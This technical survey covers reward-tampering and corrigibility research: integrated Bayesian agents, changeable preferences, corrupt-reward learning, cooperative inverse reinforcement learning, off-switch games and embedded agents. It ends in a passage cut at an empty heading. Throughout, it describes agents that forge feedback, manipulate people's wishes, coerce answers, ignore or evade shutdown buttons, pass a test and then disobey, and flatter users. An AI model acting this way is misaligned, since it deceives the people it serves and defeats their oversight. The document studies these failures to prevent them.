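Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give an example in which a system can show a man, Bob, conspiracy theories. The first exposure scores −100 by his original reward function but turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each later exposure at 100. If the system judges each step by Bob's wishes at that time, influencing him is worthwhile over any period longer than two steps.

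Judging everything by Bob's initial wishes would protect him here. But if he started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one, even if he later changed his mind. Initial wishes can also give the system a reason to change someone. For example, if a man longs to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it, a system that followed his initial ambition would encourage him to become a poet and then keep him at it.

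Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either risks unwelcome influence or is too cautious. One of the cautious objectives allows a policy only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only policy that qualifies.

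## The integrated Bayesian agent: the proof and its premises

The credulous robot gains by forging "tea" because its reward predictor treats the message as information from the owner. An integrated Bayesian agent uses the same beliefs to plan and to interpret feedback, so it treats the message as its own forgery.

### Conservation of expected evidence

Let ξ(R) be the probability that an agent gives to a reward function R before it receives some feedback data d, and let ξ(R | d) be the probability it gives to R afterwards. For a Bayesian agent, the possible later probabilities average out to the earlier one:

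Σ ξ(d) · ξ(R | d) = Σ ξ(d, R) = ξ(R), summed over all possible d.

This rule is usually called conservation of expected evidence. If one answer would raise the probability of R, some other possible answer must lower it.

The rule also covers data that the agent influences, provided that the agent accounts for its influence. Suppose the household robot assigns probability 0.2 to the owner wanting tea, and asks a leading question. An owner who wants tea will always say "tea", but an owner who wants coffee will also say "tea" a quarter of the time. The robot therefore hears "tea" with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. Hearing "tea" raises its probability that the owner wants tea to 0.5, and hearing "coffee" lowers it to 0. The average is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.2, so the leading question does not shift the robot's expected belief.

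Forging the message is the extreme case. The robot knows in advance that the message will read "tea", so it learns nothing from reading it. Everitt and Hutter write that a Bayesian agent "does not learn from an already known event".

### The integrated reward predictor

Let ao stand for the actions and observations up to some step, and d for the feedback data up to the same step. Everitt and Hutter define the integrated predictor as

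RP(ao | d) = Σ ξ(R | ao, d) · R(ao), summed over all candidate reward functions R.

The predictor scores a history with every candidate reward function and averages the results, weighting each score by the probability the agent would assign to that function after that history. The agent uses the predictor as a dynamic reward function, so the agent is time-consistent. It is also utility-preserving if it is self-corruption aware.

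The robot now values its options like this:

| What the robot does | Its later probability for tea | What it makes | Value to the robot | True expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks | 1 or 0 | The drink the owner wants | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Asks the leading question | 0.5 or 0 | The drink the owner names | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Blocks the answer | 0.2 | Coffee | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Forges "tea" | 0.2 | Coffee | 0.4 | 0.4 |

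The forged message would read "tea" whatever the owner wanted, so by Bayes' rule the probability that the owner wants tea stays at (0.2 × 1)/(0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.2. Unlike the credulous robot, the integrated robot ignores the message and makes coffee, so forging is worth exactly as much as blocking.

### A test for direct incentives

To separate direct incentives from indirect ones, Everitt and Hutter let a policy make two choices at each step: an ordinary action, and a rule for altering the incoming data. They then compare two policies, π and π′, that meet these conditions:

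- For every candidate environment and every possible true reward function, π and π′ produce each sequence of actions and observations with the same probability.
- For at least one environment and one reward function, π and π′ produce some feedback data with different probabilities.

Under their Definition 23, an agent has a direct data corruption incentive if it assigns different values to two such policies, even if neither policy is good.

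For example, the robot could make tea regardless of the message, with either an honest or a forged answer. The owner gets tea in both cases. The credulous robot values the honest version at 0.2 and the forged version at 1, so it has a direct incentive to forge the answer. The integrated robot values both at 0.2.

### The proof of Theorem 27

Theorem 27 extends this result to every integrated Bayesian agent and every pair of policies that meet the conditions. The agent's value for each policy is a sum over future steps, with the same discount factors for both policies, so it is enough to consider a single step. In the formulas below, "| π" means "given the history so far and do(πₜ = π)".

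The expected score at that step is

V(π) = Σ ξ(ao, d | π) · RP(ao | d), summed over all ao and d.

Replacing the predictor by its definition gives

V(π) = Σ ξ(ao, d | π) · Σ ξ(R | ao, d, π) · R(ao), where the inner sum is over all R.

The probability of ao and d, multiplied by the probability of R given ao and d, is the probability of all three together. So

V(π) = Σ ξ(ao, d, R | π) · R(ao), summed over all ao, d and R.

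The reward R(ao) does not depend on d. For each combination of ao and R, the agent can therefore add up the probabilities of all the data that might accompany it:

V(π) = Σ ξ(ao, R | π) · R(ao), summed over all ao and R.

The data have dropped out, and what remains is the expected true reward according to the agent's beliefs. The last step splits the probability into two factors:

ξ(ao, R | π) = ξ(R | π) · ξ(ao | R, π).

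Replacing π by π′ leaves ξ(R | π) unchanged, because the agent's choice of policy does not affect which reward function is true. It also leaves ξ(ao | R, π) unchanged, because the two policies produce the same actions and observations with equal probability in each candidate environment, and choosing a policy does not change the weights on the environments. The agent therefore gives π and π′ the same value.

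The proof also works for a self-corruption unaware agent if do(πₜ = π) becomes do(πₜ = πₜ₊₁ = … = π).

The formula for expected true reward holds for any policy, even one with no matching partner. It implies that altered data can raise the agent's value only by changing what the agent later does or observes. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* uses the same step for an agent that cannot perceive its reward. Replacing the hidden reward with its expected value given the agent's history leaves each policy's expected utility unchanged.

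Everitt and Hutter introduce one premise without comment. In the printed proof, the probability of R depends at first only on the data, but in the next line it also depends on the actions, the observations and the policy. This change matters because the policy contains the rule for altering the data. If the robot interpreted the forged message without knowing that rule, it would believe the message, as the credulous robot does.

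### One set of beliefs, updated exactly

If the predictor had its own beliefs, ξ̂, the proof would multiply ξ(ao, d | π) by ξ̂(R | ao, d), and the product would not be the agent's joint probability of ao, d and R. Summing over d would then no longer remove the data, so an agent with a separate predictor needs other safeguards.

The shared beliefs do not have to be accurate. An agent with badly mistaken beliefs still has no direct incentive to corrupt its data, though it may learn the wrong goal from that data.

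The updating must be exact, or close to it. Suppose the robot doesn't fully discount its forged message and assigns tea a probability p instead of 0.2. If it plans with this mistaken probability, forging will look better than blocking once p is above 0.4, and better than asking once p is above 0.6. The value of an honest answer gives the robot some room for error, and it would have less if the owner refused to answer. Everitt and Hutter see impracticality as the main drawback of their design, since full Bayesian reasoning is often computationally intractable and engineers find separate components convenient.

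The agent must also maximise expected true reward rather than its predictor's output. An agent that maximised the output could overwrite it without changing the data. Theorem 22 extends the earlier result about perfect reward signals to agents that learn from feedback.

### Why the comparison is contrived

Everitt and Hutter call their set-up "somewhat contrived" because the two policies have to behave identically even though one of them usually has better information. Honest answers let the robot make whichever drink the owner wants, tea or coffee. No policy that forges the answer can match this behaviour, so the theorem does not compare a policy that asks and obeys with one that forges the answer.

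The formula for expected true reward gives 0.6 for asking and 0.4 for forging. More generally, an agent can always ignore data it has received, so data it can get without giving up reward cannot lower the expected reward of its best policy. Such data raise that expected reward if some of them would lead the agent to a better action. The integrated agent therefore seeks out informative feedback, unlike the aware robot with a stationary reward function, which would give up some reward to avoid an answer.

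Unaltered data are often, but not always, more informative than altered data. If a faulty microphone garbled half the owner's answers, the robot could learn more by rewiring it. The owner would want that alteration, but the theorem would not prevent an equally informative one that the owner did not want. Everitt and Hutter also warn that the agent may come to prefer situations that look good because of corrupted data. If the feedback is only a number, for example, the agent may be unable to tell whether it earned a high number or something corrupted the feedback.

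### People whose wishes can change

The proof requires that the agent's actions cannot change the true reward function. This assumption is hardest to defend when the reward function represents what a person wants.

Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. If the assistant's training rewards her eventual satisfaction, it may learn to soothe her worries about her health instead of encouraging better habits. Alice would end up truly satisfied, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she first gave the instruction.

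To model such cases, they give the person a "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates events. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change the person's cognitive state as well as the outside world. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

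Theorem 27 cannot resolve this ambiguity, because the designer has to choose R before the proof starts. If R represents the person's initial wishes, it is fixed and the premise holds, but the system may then prevent those wishes from changing. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot that continues to encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that its user would otherwise have begun to question.

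Alternatively, R could be a fixed rule that scores each moment by the wishes the person shows at that moment. The premise still holds formally because the rule never changes, but the agent can now gain reward by influencing the person's wishes. The robot could earn more by persuading its owner to want tea than by asking, without falsifying any data. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning already come close to this, since they usually count a user's clicks as reward when they occur, whatever the user wanted before.

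More mathematics may not settle which wishes should count. Carroll and colleagues show that the same states, actions and numbers can describe harmful influence in one scenario and welcome influence in another. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people generally manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose wishes, past or present, should take priority.

### Rewards that depend on observations

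In Theorem 27, the true reward function takes actions and observations as its input, so the robot could still tape a photograph of tea over its camera. The robot discounts a forged message as evidence about the reward function because it knows where the message came from. But the photograph is part of the reward function's input, so knowing where it came from makes no difference unless the function penalises taping it there.

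Everitt and Hutter argue that feedback from people can limit this problem. The owner can report that there is no tea on the table, and the agent will expect less reward from similar tricks. It then has to do something useful or find a new way to exploit the reward function. How well this works depends on how quickly the agent learns from feedback, how many tricks remain, and whether the feedback stays honest. Removing the incentive to corrupt the data therefore matters here too.

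Defining reward on the real state of the world would avoid the problem with the photograph but could make the reward impossible to learn. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* describes two hypotheses that predict the same observations but under which opposite actions are best. The agent therefore cannot learn from any experiment which action it should take, even though conservation of expected evidence still holds and the agent does the best it can by its own beliefs.

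The essay's remedy is to attach rewards only to states that differ in their observable consequences. For any such reward function, some experiment gives an estimate of the reward that is correct on average. The experiment may have serious drawbacks. In one illustration, an agent makes paper clips inside a box with a shuttered window, and opening the shutter to check on the paper clips ruins them. Asking people questions can also have drawbacks, so an agent that learns from their answers has to decide when an answer is useful enough to justify asking.

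### Direct learning in the 2021 paper

In their 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues call this approach direct learning. The agent tries to maximise the intended reward function itself, and uses feedback only as evidence of what that function is. It cannot tamper with the intended function, because the function lies outside its influence by definition. The authors drop the comparison between matched policies and instead ask what reasons the agent could have for influencing the data. Their answer relies on three assumptions:

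- The data are private, so they affect the world only through the agent's own actions. This would fail if a second robot overheard the owner's answer and began to boil water.
- The intended reward function carries no information about how the world will change. This would fail if an owner who wanted coffee was also likely to go out and buy milk.
- Rewards do not depend on the data. This would fail if the owner's praise was valuable in itself, however the robot obtained it.

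Under the first and third assumptions, the data can affect rewards only through the agent's own later actions, so they matter to the agent only as information. Under the second assumption, they are informative only about the intended reward function. The agent can therefore want to influence the data only to make them more informative about that function, which is Claim 4. If the agent is also unsure how its environment works, the paper adds further conditions, including that those unknown workings must not directly affect the data.

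Theorem 27 gives an exact equality, but only for policies that behave identically. Claim 4 applies more widely. It identifies one possible incentive to influence the data and rules out any others, but does not prove that an agent will have that incentive.

In the gridworld of rocks and diamonds, a direct learner that knows the user is trustworthy visits the user as soon as possible and then collects diamonds. If the gridworld also contained an untrustworthy source, the agent would not revise its estimate based on that source's reports.

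Everitt and colleagues warn that programming such an agent to judge every simulated future by the estimate it has learned so far would produce an unaware agent instead.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

A well-known version of direct learning is a game in which a human and a robot share the same reward. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes this reward depend on a fixed parameter θ. The human knows θ from the start, while the robot knows only how likely each value is. Both see the state of the world and each other's actions, so the human's behaviour serves as the feedback data.

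Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning also infers a goal from behaviour, but it leaves out teaching because it assumes that the person acts efficiently and ignores the robot. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible will not stop to show the robot where the spare coffee is. In the cooperative game, the shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, though the designers specified neither aim. The robot always aims to maximise the human's reward, so it does not start wanting coffee for itself.

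In one example, each paper clip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.51 and the robot initially considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. A human who ignored what the robot would learn from the choice would make two paper clips, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude only that θ was above one half, and would make 90 paper clips, worth 45.9. But if both understood that making one item of each kind signalled almost no preference, the human could do that instead, for a reward of 1. The robot would then make 50 of each, worth 50, so the human would lose 0.02 on the first step and gain 4.1 on the second.

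Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best joint plan does not always have the human act as if the robot were absent. They also prove that finding the best joint plan is equivalent to solving a single-agent planning problem whose hidden state consists of the state of the world and θ. At least one best plan depends only on the current state and the robot's beliefs about θ.

The single-agent problem is still difficult because its set of actions grows exponentially with the number of possible reward parameters. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that the human has full information to remove an exponential factor from the computation, and it relaxes the assumption that the human is rational. This made it possible to solve larger problems, in which the human taught the robot and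 the robot earned more reward by interpreting the human's actions as teaching.

The game shares the main weakness of Theorem 27, since θ cannot change. It can also violate the assumptions behind Claim 4. A human who makes paper clips to teach the robot also adds to the stock of paper clips, so the data affect both the world and the reward. The robot may then want to influence the human's actions for both the paper clips and the information. This would serve the shared reward, but the robot would no longer value the data only for learning.

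### When the agent wants to know too much

An incentive to gather information is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues give forceful interrogation as an example of how it could go wrong. Suppose the owner is polite and answers "whatever is easiest" half the time, regardless of what they want. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. If pressing the owner always produces a true answer, it is worth 0.6 before the robot subtracts any harm. The robot will press the owner if it expects the harm to reduce that value by less than 0.1.

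The harm counts only if the candidate reward functions penalise it. For a choice between tea and coffee, even a small penalty for intimidation should deter the agent. But if the same choice involved rewards a thousand times larger, the answer would be worth up to 100 more, and the same penalty might not be enough. If frightened people say whatever will end the questioning, an agent that knows this has less reason to coerce them, because it will learn little from their answers.

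An unaware agent that optimises its current reward function normally has no such incentive, but it also has no reason to seek information. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the two designs in an agent that learns directly but plans as if nobody will alter its learning process. This agent would seek information but have no reason to resist if its users switched off the learning and fixed its reward function at the current estimate.

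## When the agent's model of the evidence is wrong

Theorem 27 shows that an integrated Bayesian agent has no direct incentive to corrupt its data, but only according to the agent's own beliefs. An agent that is wrong about where its evidence comes from may still corrupt the data.

Suppose the household robot wrongly believes that a forged answer is as truthful as a real one. For example, it might think the forging action only switches to a clearer channel. Whether it asks or forges, it expects to hear "tea" with probability 0.2 and to make the right drink afterwards.

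| What the robot does | Value to the robot | True expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Asks | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Forges "tea" | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Blocks the answer | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The robot is indifferent between asking and forging, so even a slight penalty for asking would make it forge. The message would then read "tea", and the robot would become certain that its owner wants tea. The robot's forecasts still satisfy conservation of expected evidence, because it expects its later probability for tea to average 0.2. In reality, forging always raises that probability to 1.

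### Why the designer has to supply the likelihood

To interpret a message, the robot needs a likelihood, the probability of each message given what the owner wants and what the robot has done. The robot can't learn this from its own data, because it observes the owner's messages but not what the owner wants.

Suppose the owner's wish varies from day to day and the robot hears "tea" on 20 per cent of days. The owner may want tea on 20 per cent of days and always tell the truth, or may want tea on 80 per cent of days and always name the other drink. The robot should serve the named drink in the first case and the other drink in the second, but both explanations predict the same messages however long it listens.

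The designer therefore has to supply the likelihood, often by assuming that people act more or less rationally. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) points out that many combinations of a goal and a way of pursuing it can explain the same behaviour, and that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to find the right one. AIXI's preference for short programs would therefore not solve the problem. Even after the designer chooses a type of behaviour to assume, small errors in that assumption can greatly change the inferred goal. The paper also cites 2019 work on learning a model of behaviour from examples with known reward functions, but someone outside the system has to provide those examples.

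### Markov decision processes with corrupt reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study a simple case in which the feedback is a number. They start from a Markov decision process, in which the agent sees the current state, and this state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. They then add a corruption function C for each state s:

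observed reward in s = C_s(true reward in s).

The agent receives an observed reward, which can differ from the true reward that the designers care about. For example, a house robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The corruption function for the shower then turns every true reward into 1. This definition of corruption covers badly chosen reward functions as well as tampering, so it includes the CoastRunners boat. Corruption is harder to deal with than ordinary noise because averaging many observations does not remove a systematic error.

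The paper measures performance by regret, which is how much less true reward the agent can expect in an environment than the best policy for that environment would earn. Worst-case regret is the largest regret across the environments the agent might face.

Theorem 11 is a "no free lunch" result. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, every policy has at least half the worst-case regret of the worst policy. To prove this, Everitt and colleagues pair each environment with a mirror image. Each true reward r becomes 1 − r, and the corruption function changes to keep the observed rewards the same. The agent cannot tell the two environments apart, so it behaves identically in both. If it earns a total true reward of G over t steps in the original, it earns t − G in the mirror image. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could earn in the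 original. Then

- regret in the original = M − G;
- regret in the mirror image = (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m.

These add up to M − m, so at least one is at least half of M − m. The theorem follows by choosing the environment in which M − m, the largest possible regret, is greatest.

The robot in the shower could bake cakes instead, but it cannot rule out that the reward for cakes is the corrupt one. Everitt and colleagues do not find the theorem surprising, because allowing every possible corruption function removes any connection between observed and true rewards.

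### Allowing for corruption is not enough

The paper then makes the problem easier by assuming that some states are certain to be free of corruption and that at most q of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. It also assumes that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high rewards are common. For example, at least half of the risky states might have a true reward of 1/2 or more.

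Everitt and colleagues compare two Bayesian agents under these assumptions. The RL agent maximises the reward it expects to observe. The CR agent (for "corrupt reward") uses observed rewards only as evidence and maximises expected true reward, as an integrated Bayesian agent does. They prove (Theorem 16) that both can do almost as badly as possible. For any number n of risky states, at least two of which may be corrupt, there is a set of environments in which each agent's worst-case regret per step approaches 1 − 1/n. This limit is 0.96 when n is 25.

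The RL agent fails because it goes to the state with the highest observed reward, which may be corrupt. For the CR agent, suppose that after visiting every state it settles on a state s\* that does not have the lowest observed reward. The set contains another environment with the same observed rewards, where s\* has the lowest possible true reward, 1/n, and the state with the lowest observed reward has a true reward of 1. Only these two states need to be corrupt. The CR agent still goes to s\* and earns 1/n per step, while the best policy earns 1.

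The CR agent gives every environment in the set, including the true one, some probability. It fails because its data never contradict its wrong guess. But this is a worst-case result, and the CR agent still does as well as possible on average under its own prior. A prior that reflected which states were likely to be corrupt could make the bad case very unlikely. The theorem also requires a prior that leads the agent to prefer a single state, which excludes some very even priors.

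### Choosing at random among good states

If the designers cannot supply a good prior, they can make the agent optimise less hard. The paper's quantilising agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. Under the same assumptions, with N states and δ = 1 − √(q/N), its long-run regret per step is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/N))².

If 0.1 per cent of states are corrupt, the upper bound on the agent's average regret is about 0.06. Choosing at random among states with high observed reward helps because a corrupt state often looks best to a maximising agent. The guarantee is much weaker when the agent has to keep moving between states to earn reward.

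Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles with a reward of 0.1. The comparison included ordinary Q-learning, which took a random action 10 per cent of the time, and a "softmax" version that favoured actions with higher estimated values. Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps. The table gives the average true reward per step.

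| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The Q-learning agent observed an average reward of about 0.92 but earned almost no true reward. The quantilising agents did better, though their results varied widely from run to run. With one goal tile and δ = 0.8, an agent that chose evenly between the goal tile and the corrupt tile would have earned about 0.45, whereas the agent in the experiment earned 0.05. The grid also had fewer high-reward states than the theorem assumes. The experiments did not include the CR agent, so the evidence against it is only theoretical.

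### Learning about one state from another

In standard reinforcement learning, a robot observes the reward for standing in the shower only while it is there. If corruption makes that reward look higher than it is, the robot gets no evidence to the contrary. Everitt and colleagues call feedback "decoupled" if it can be about a state other than the one the agent is in. For example, a supervisor in the kitchen could tell the robot that standing in the shower is useless.

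By Theorem 19, if at most q states are corrupt, the agent can recover the true reward function when it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, the agent takes a majority vote, which works because at most q reports are wrong and the correct reports, of which there are more than q, all agree. The agent can learn every reward in a finite expected time, although the paper's upper bound on that time grows exponentially with the distance between states. By Theorem 20, the CR agent's regret per step then falls to zero in the long run.

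The same principle would help the household robot. If it can ask its owner through three separate channels and at most one is corrupt, it can believe any answer that at least two of them give. With only two channels, it could not tell which to believe if the two answers conflicted.

The theorem assumes that corruption depends on the agent's state, which is reasonable for a faulty sensor. But a majority vote doesn't help if the owner makes the same mistake on every channel, or if the robot forges two of the three answers. The paper leaves open what happens when the agent can influence the corruption or be wrong about its own state.

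Everitt and colleagues think supervisors' evaluations and stories about human values could realistically meet the condition. They consider cooperative inverse reinforcement learning a borderline case, because a person's actions mostly reveal the value of nearby states. In their two-state example, whenever the agent lets the person influence what happens in the second state, it sees the person try to stay there. Either the person likes the second state, or the agent's sensors misread the person's actions there. Both explanations predict the same observations, and nothing in the first state can help the agent decide between them. If the agent considers a sensor fault less likely, it will stay in the second state forever, even if the person wanted the first.

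### Corruption that reinforces itself

An agent has an indirect data corruption incentive if it prefers a policy that corrupts data for a reason other than the altered data. Everitt and Hutter regard this as dangerous mainly when the corruption reinforces itself. Otherwise, the agent will eventually switch to a policy that does not corrupt the data, and people can then correct the agent.

In their Example 33, an agent with a stationary reward function uses the lookup-table predictor. One action, a′, adds an entry to the table that gives a reward of 1 for taking a′ again at the next step. If the agent tries a′ once, its updated reward function rewards repeating it, and the agent may continue forever if the rewards that follow are not much lower than those from the alternatives.

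Feedback about other situations can also help. If the table already gives a′ a reward of 0, the agent may never try it. If it does, further entries can discourage it from repeating a′. But Everitt and Hutter point out that one can always define a more corrupting action that overwrites enough of these entries. If the predictor learned more slowly, the agent would have to repeat that action several times before it became self-reinforcing, but the predictor would also respond more slowly to people's corrections.

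A robot with a mistaken likelihood can fall into a similar trap. Suppose the owner always wants the same drink, and the robot believes that every message is 95 per cent accurate, even one it forged itself. One forged "tea" raises its probability for tea from 0.2 to 0.83, and a second raises it to 0.99. An honest "coffee" would only lower it to 0.83, and the robot makes tea whenever the probability is above one third. One more answer therefore can't change what the robot does, so it won't ask for one if asking carries even a tiny penalty. Two honest "coffee" answers would return the probability to 0.2, but the robot considers that outcome very unlikely.

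*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses a theory from economics to describe such traps for an agent whose candidate models are all wrong in some way. As data accumulate, the agent's beliefs concentrate on the models that come closest to the truth for the actions it takes. An action is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if the data it produces support beliefs under which that action is best. At such an equilibrium, the agent can keep behaving badly even though it learns and plans correctly within its models.

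Xu and colleagues apply this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. They attribute it to a failure to distinguish approval from accuracy. They report that experiments on six language models matched their predictions, and that the models behaved safely only within narrow ranges of reward settings. Such experiments cannot show that the models hold the beliefs the theory assigns to them. They propose designing the agent's prior so that no belief it could learn would justify unsafe behaviour, but this again requires the designer to choose the right prior.

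Only some errors of this kind trap the agent. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) describes a firm that chooses between two prices while it learns about demand. In each period, it draws one of two imperfect models at random, according to its current beliefs, and acts as if that model were true. If each model recommends a price that produces data favouring that model, the firm will settle on one price forever, possibly the wrong one. But if one model is closer to the truth at both prices, and the firm initially gives both models some probability, it will come to believe the closer one.

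### When the agent ignores correction

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) gives some support to the hope that people could still switch off an agent that has learned the wrong goal. If a robot is unsure whether an action is good, a person's decision to switch it off is evidence that the action is bad. The paper proves that the robot never has an incentive to disable the switch if the person acts rationally. But the robot has less reason to keep the switch as the expected value of its action moves further from zero in either direction. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds that if the person is not fully rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. This second paper leaves the effect of the robot's prior to future work.

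Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), shows how a programming error can remove a robot's incentive to obey. In the example, a person knows a parameter θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and recommends actions to the robot. A safe action earns 1, and a risky action earns 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50. The robot's reward function has a 10 per cent chance of containing a sign error that makes the risky action appear to be worth 2 + 52θ.

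A faulty robot thinks that the risky action is worth at least 2 whatever θ is, so it takes that action regardless of what the person recommends. With probability 0.05, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which costs 50. Even if every other case earned the maximum of 2, the average would be 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6. Carey then adds a shutdown button and tests several remedies:

- If the robot decides for itself whether to obey the button, the faulty robot ignores it, because shutting down is worth nothing to it.
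- If the designers hard-code obedience, the person can recommend the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys. This earns an average of 0.9.
- If the robot can also avoid the state in which the button works, the faulty robot does so, and the average is negative again.
- If the designers offer a large reward for shutting down, a robot with the correct reward function shuts down too, and nobody gains anything.
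- If the designers compensate the robot for the reward it loses by shutting down, the result depends on whether avoiding the button brings a small cost or a small benefit. The faulty robot accepts shutdown in the first case and avoids the button in the second.

The off-switch theorem does not apply here because it assumes that the robot has correct beliefs about what the person wants. Carey argues that a wrong prior would cause the same problems as the sign error.

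Carey also considers a safeguard in which the robot initially follows every order and checks whether its model predicts them. If the model predicts badly, the robot defers to the person permanently. This safeguard fails if the model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The robot will then predict the person's orders perfectly, pass the test and choose the bad action every time afterwards. If the good action is to shut down, the robot will ignore all shutdown orders after the test.

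Carey therefore calls for a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system has serious errors. The robot should also have a slight incentive to keep the module. Nayebi's later design moves in this direction by using a separate utility function for deference.

A comment on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* accepts that Carey has identified a real problem, but replies that "every method can fail if you implement it wrongly". This is true of Carey's module as well, but less has to be right in a small module, so engineers can check it more easily than a prior over everything a person might want. The post itself argues that obedience can disappear without a programming error, after small changes to the assumptions that the game happens only once, that the person is rational and that feedback is free. It also suggests that nearly corrigible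 agents may still avoid the worst outcomes.

In a more recent example, the only mistake is a strong initial belief in the wrong goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot who take turns adding blocks to a structure. The person wants one of two shapes. For the first shape, the next block has to go at the side. For the second, it can go either at the side or on top. The robot assumes that the person acts as if working alone, so it gives a block at the side probability 1 under the first shape and 1/2 under the second. If b is its initial probability for the first shape, a block at the side raises this to

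b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b).

With b = 0.3, the result is only 0.46, so the robot builds the second shape. Placing a block on top would not help either, because the robot would then add the side block that completes the second shape. Whenever b is below one third, nothing the person can do on that turn will get the first shape built.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by changing the likelihood. Their robot assumes that the person chooses actions partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the second shape would put the block on top to make this clear, so a block at the side indicates the first shape. For a particular class of games, they prove that a robot reasoning this way identifies the goal in one step, whatever it initially believed. Earlier researchers had worried that such a robot would misunderstand people who were not trying to teach it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply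 that the robot would still respond more readily to what people do, giving those people more control over the result.

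## When the agent is part of the world it models

The theorems so far treat the agent like someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) points out that nothing in such a game can reach out of the console and operate on the player's brain. A real agent's memory, code and computations are physical parts of the world it acts on, so events in that world can change them. Researchers call such an agent embedded.

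Everitt and Hutter partly allow for this. In their model, an action or an accident can replace the agent's policy between steps. But the agent still plans from a true record of its history, and they assume that it already has correct beliefs about how its later selves will choose.

### Altered memories

In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), Orseau and Ring let the environment write the agent's memory. At each step, the environment outputs an entire history, which may be true or forged, and the agent plans as if it were true.

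An agent with a fixed deterministic policy can detect some forged memories by working out what it would have done at each point in the recorded history. If any recorded action differs, the record is false. But an environment can alter the memory any number of times without failing this test. For example, it could let the agent act for ten steps, delete the last five and change the last remaining observation. The agent would have chosen every recorded action, because the changed observation comes after all of them. If the environment repeated this for 1,000 steps, it would alter the memory 100 times, and the agent would remember only 500 steps.

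A reliable clock would expose the missing steps, so the environment would have to invent a history of the right length. Orseau and Ring argue, without full proofs, that it could do this indefinitely to agents that seek reward or accurate predictions, because their behaviour can settle into a pattern that a program can reproduce. The environment can then compute which actions a convincing forgery must contain. Orseau and Ring expect that an environment could deceive a knowledge-seeking agent only a finite number of times. If that agent's actions were predictable, it would never try some experiments, which would contradict an earlier proof that it learns its environment. However, Orseau and Ring do not rule out forgeries that systematically rewrite a true history.

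The integrated Bayesian robot also relies on its memory to discount forged feedback. If it forged the answer "tea" and then lost the record of doing so, it would believe the message and make tea, which has a true expected value of 0.2. A robot that foresaw this would have no reason to delete the record itself, because forging the answer and forgetting it is also worth only 0.2 by its present beliefs. But Theorem 27 does not rule out this mistake if an accident or another person deletes the record.

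Forgetting also changes which policies are best. Orseau and Ring describe an environment that resets the agent's memory to the same state after every unrewarded step. From the third step onwards, the agent earns 1 if its action differs from the one it took at the second step, and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent always has the same memory, so it repeats itself and earns nothing. An agent that chooses between two actions by tossing a coin earns 1/2 per step on average. A Bayesian agent with a perfect memory never needs to randomise in this way.

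An agent that knows its memory may be false faces a regress. To work out how it came to have its present memory, it has to know how it acted earlier. That depends on what it remembered then and on how it expected to act now. Orseau and Ring cut the regress short by treating all past action sequences of the same length as equally likely. The weight of an environment q, given a memory m, is then proportional to

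w(q) · Σ γₜ · (share of t-step action sequences after which q outputs m), summed over all times t.

Here w(q) is the prior weight of q, and γₜ is a weight on time t. The time weights must shrink for the sum to be finite, so the agent is biased towards believing it is early in its life. Orseau and Ring concede that there may be "no perfect, canonical way to assign these probabilities".

### Effects outside the intended channels

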